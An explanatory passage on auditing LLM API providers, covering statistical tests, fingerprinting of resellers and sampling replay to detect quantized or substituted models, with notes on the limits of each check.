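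In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantized or watermarked models at a 5% significance level. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions. It detected every substitution of one model for another except those between related Llama models, which it detected about 75% of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at under $1 per audit, and flagged 11. Perplexity failed on all four models. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the printed examples suggest a narrower choice of words. When asked to continue a passage about a book of film interviews, Perplexity's version gave the same publisher and year all three times. A lower temperature could produce this without any change to the model. The paper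 discloses that Liang co-founded Together.ai, whose services all passed.

A two-sample test can't distinguish a substituted model from an honest provider's decoding settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate them by fitting a single temperature to the whole batch of responses, which absorbs much of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the responses that are still far too improbable under the claimed model. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. In one of the other three tests, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the audit never detected it.

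Under the same definition of honest behaviour, the two-sample test had no power against 10% substitution in the tests with short responses. The method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which compares each response with 100 from a local copy, had no power in those tests either. In that paper's own experiments, the method had also missed 8-bit versions of two models.

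Detection also depends on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could detect 4-bit quantization with a prompt that had many plausible answers, but could barely detect it with one that had few. It could not detect small changes in temperature, which suits an auditor who cares only about the model.

The need for such audits is clearest with resellers that offer commercial models without disclosing how they obtain them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of these services in 187 research papers. They tested 24 models across three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a medical exam through Google's service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a drop in score doesn't identify the cause, and that a fingerprint match with another model is only supporting evidence.

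For downloadable models, greedy decoding is a compromise, because it can be replayed without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq and SiliconFlow appeared to serve what they advertised. The other three differed more, but two used an older template for formatting prompts, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by running the proper model only for greedy requests.

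### What a successful replay proves

A close match over enough tokens is strong evidence that the output came from this model, with this prompt, these settings and this seed. It doesn't show that the provider chose the seed fairly. *Loud* has a probability of 3% under pure sampling, so a provider that wanted that word would have to try about 33 seeds on average to get it, and the result would replay perfectly. The customer or auditor should therefore set the seed. Replay also can't reveal responses that the provider left out of its log.

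Activation-DiFR, a companion method by Karvonen and colleagues, compares compressed values from a model's internal calculations and can detect 4-bit weights from just two tokens. However, a provider could pass this check with text the model did not choose, by running that text through the correct model and sending the genuine values. Detecting this requires replaying the sampling.

An examiner usually has neither the prompt nor the seed for an essay found elsewhere. Even an examiner who had both couldn't tell from a replay who wrote the essay, because a user can write an essay and ask a model to repeat it.

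A replay doesn't show whether an agent behaved acceptably, since a harmful command replays as well as a harmless one. But it can help explain the command. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) keeps the noise fixed and changes a model's input to see how a piece of student writing would have turned out with the new input. An investigator could do the same with an agent's instructions to see whether one of them led to the command.

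### What the auditor needs

Replay requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. The auditor also needs the seed, the settings, the sampling code and the exact prompt. The prompt includes hidden instructions, formatting and, for an agent, everything it had read before each action. Keeping logs of all this may conflict with users' privacy.

The check takes relatively little computation, because the model can process an existing text three to five times as fast as it can generate a new one, and the auditor has to check only a sample. A harder practical problem is speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to replay one version of it but haven't tested their method. The provider would have to log, for each token, whether the main model accepted, replaced or added it.
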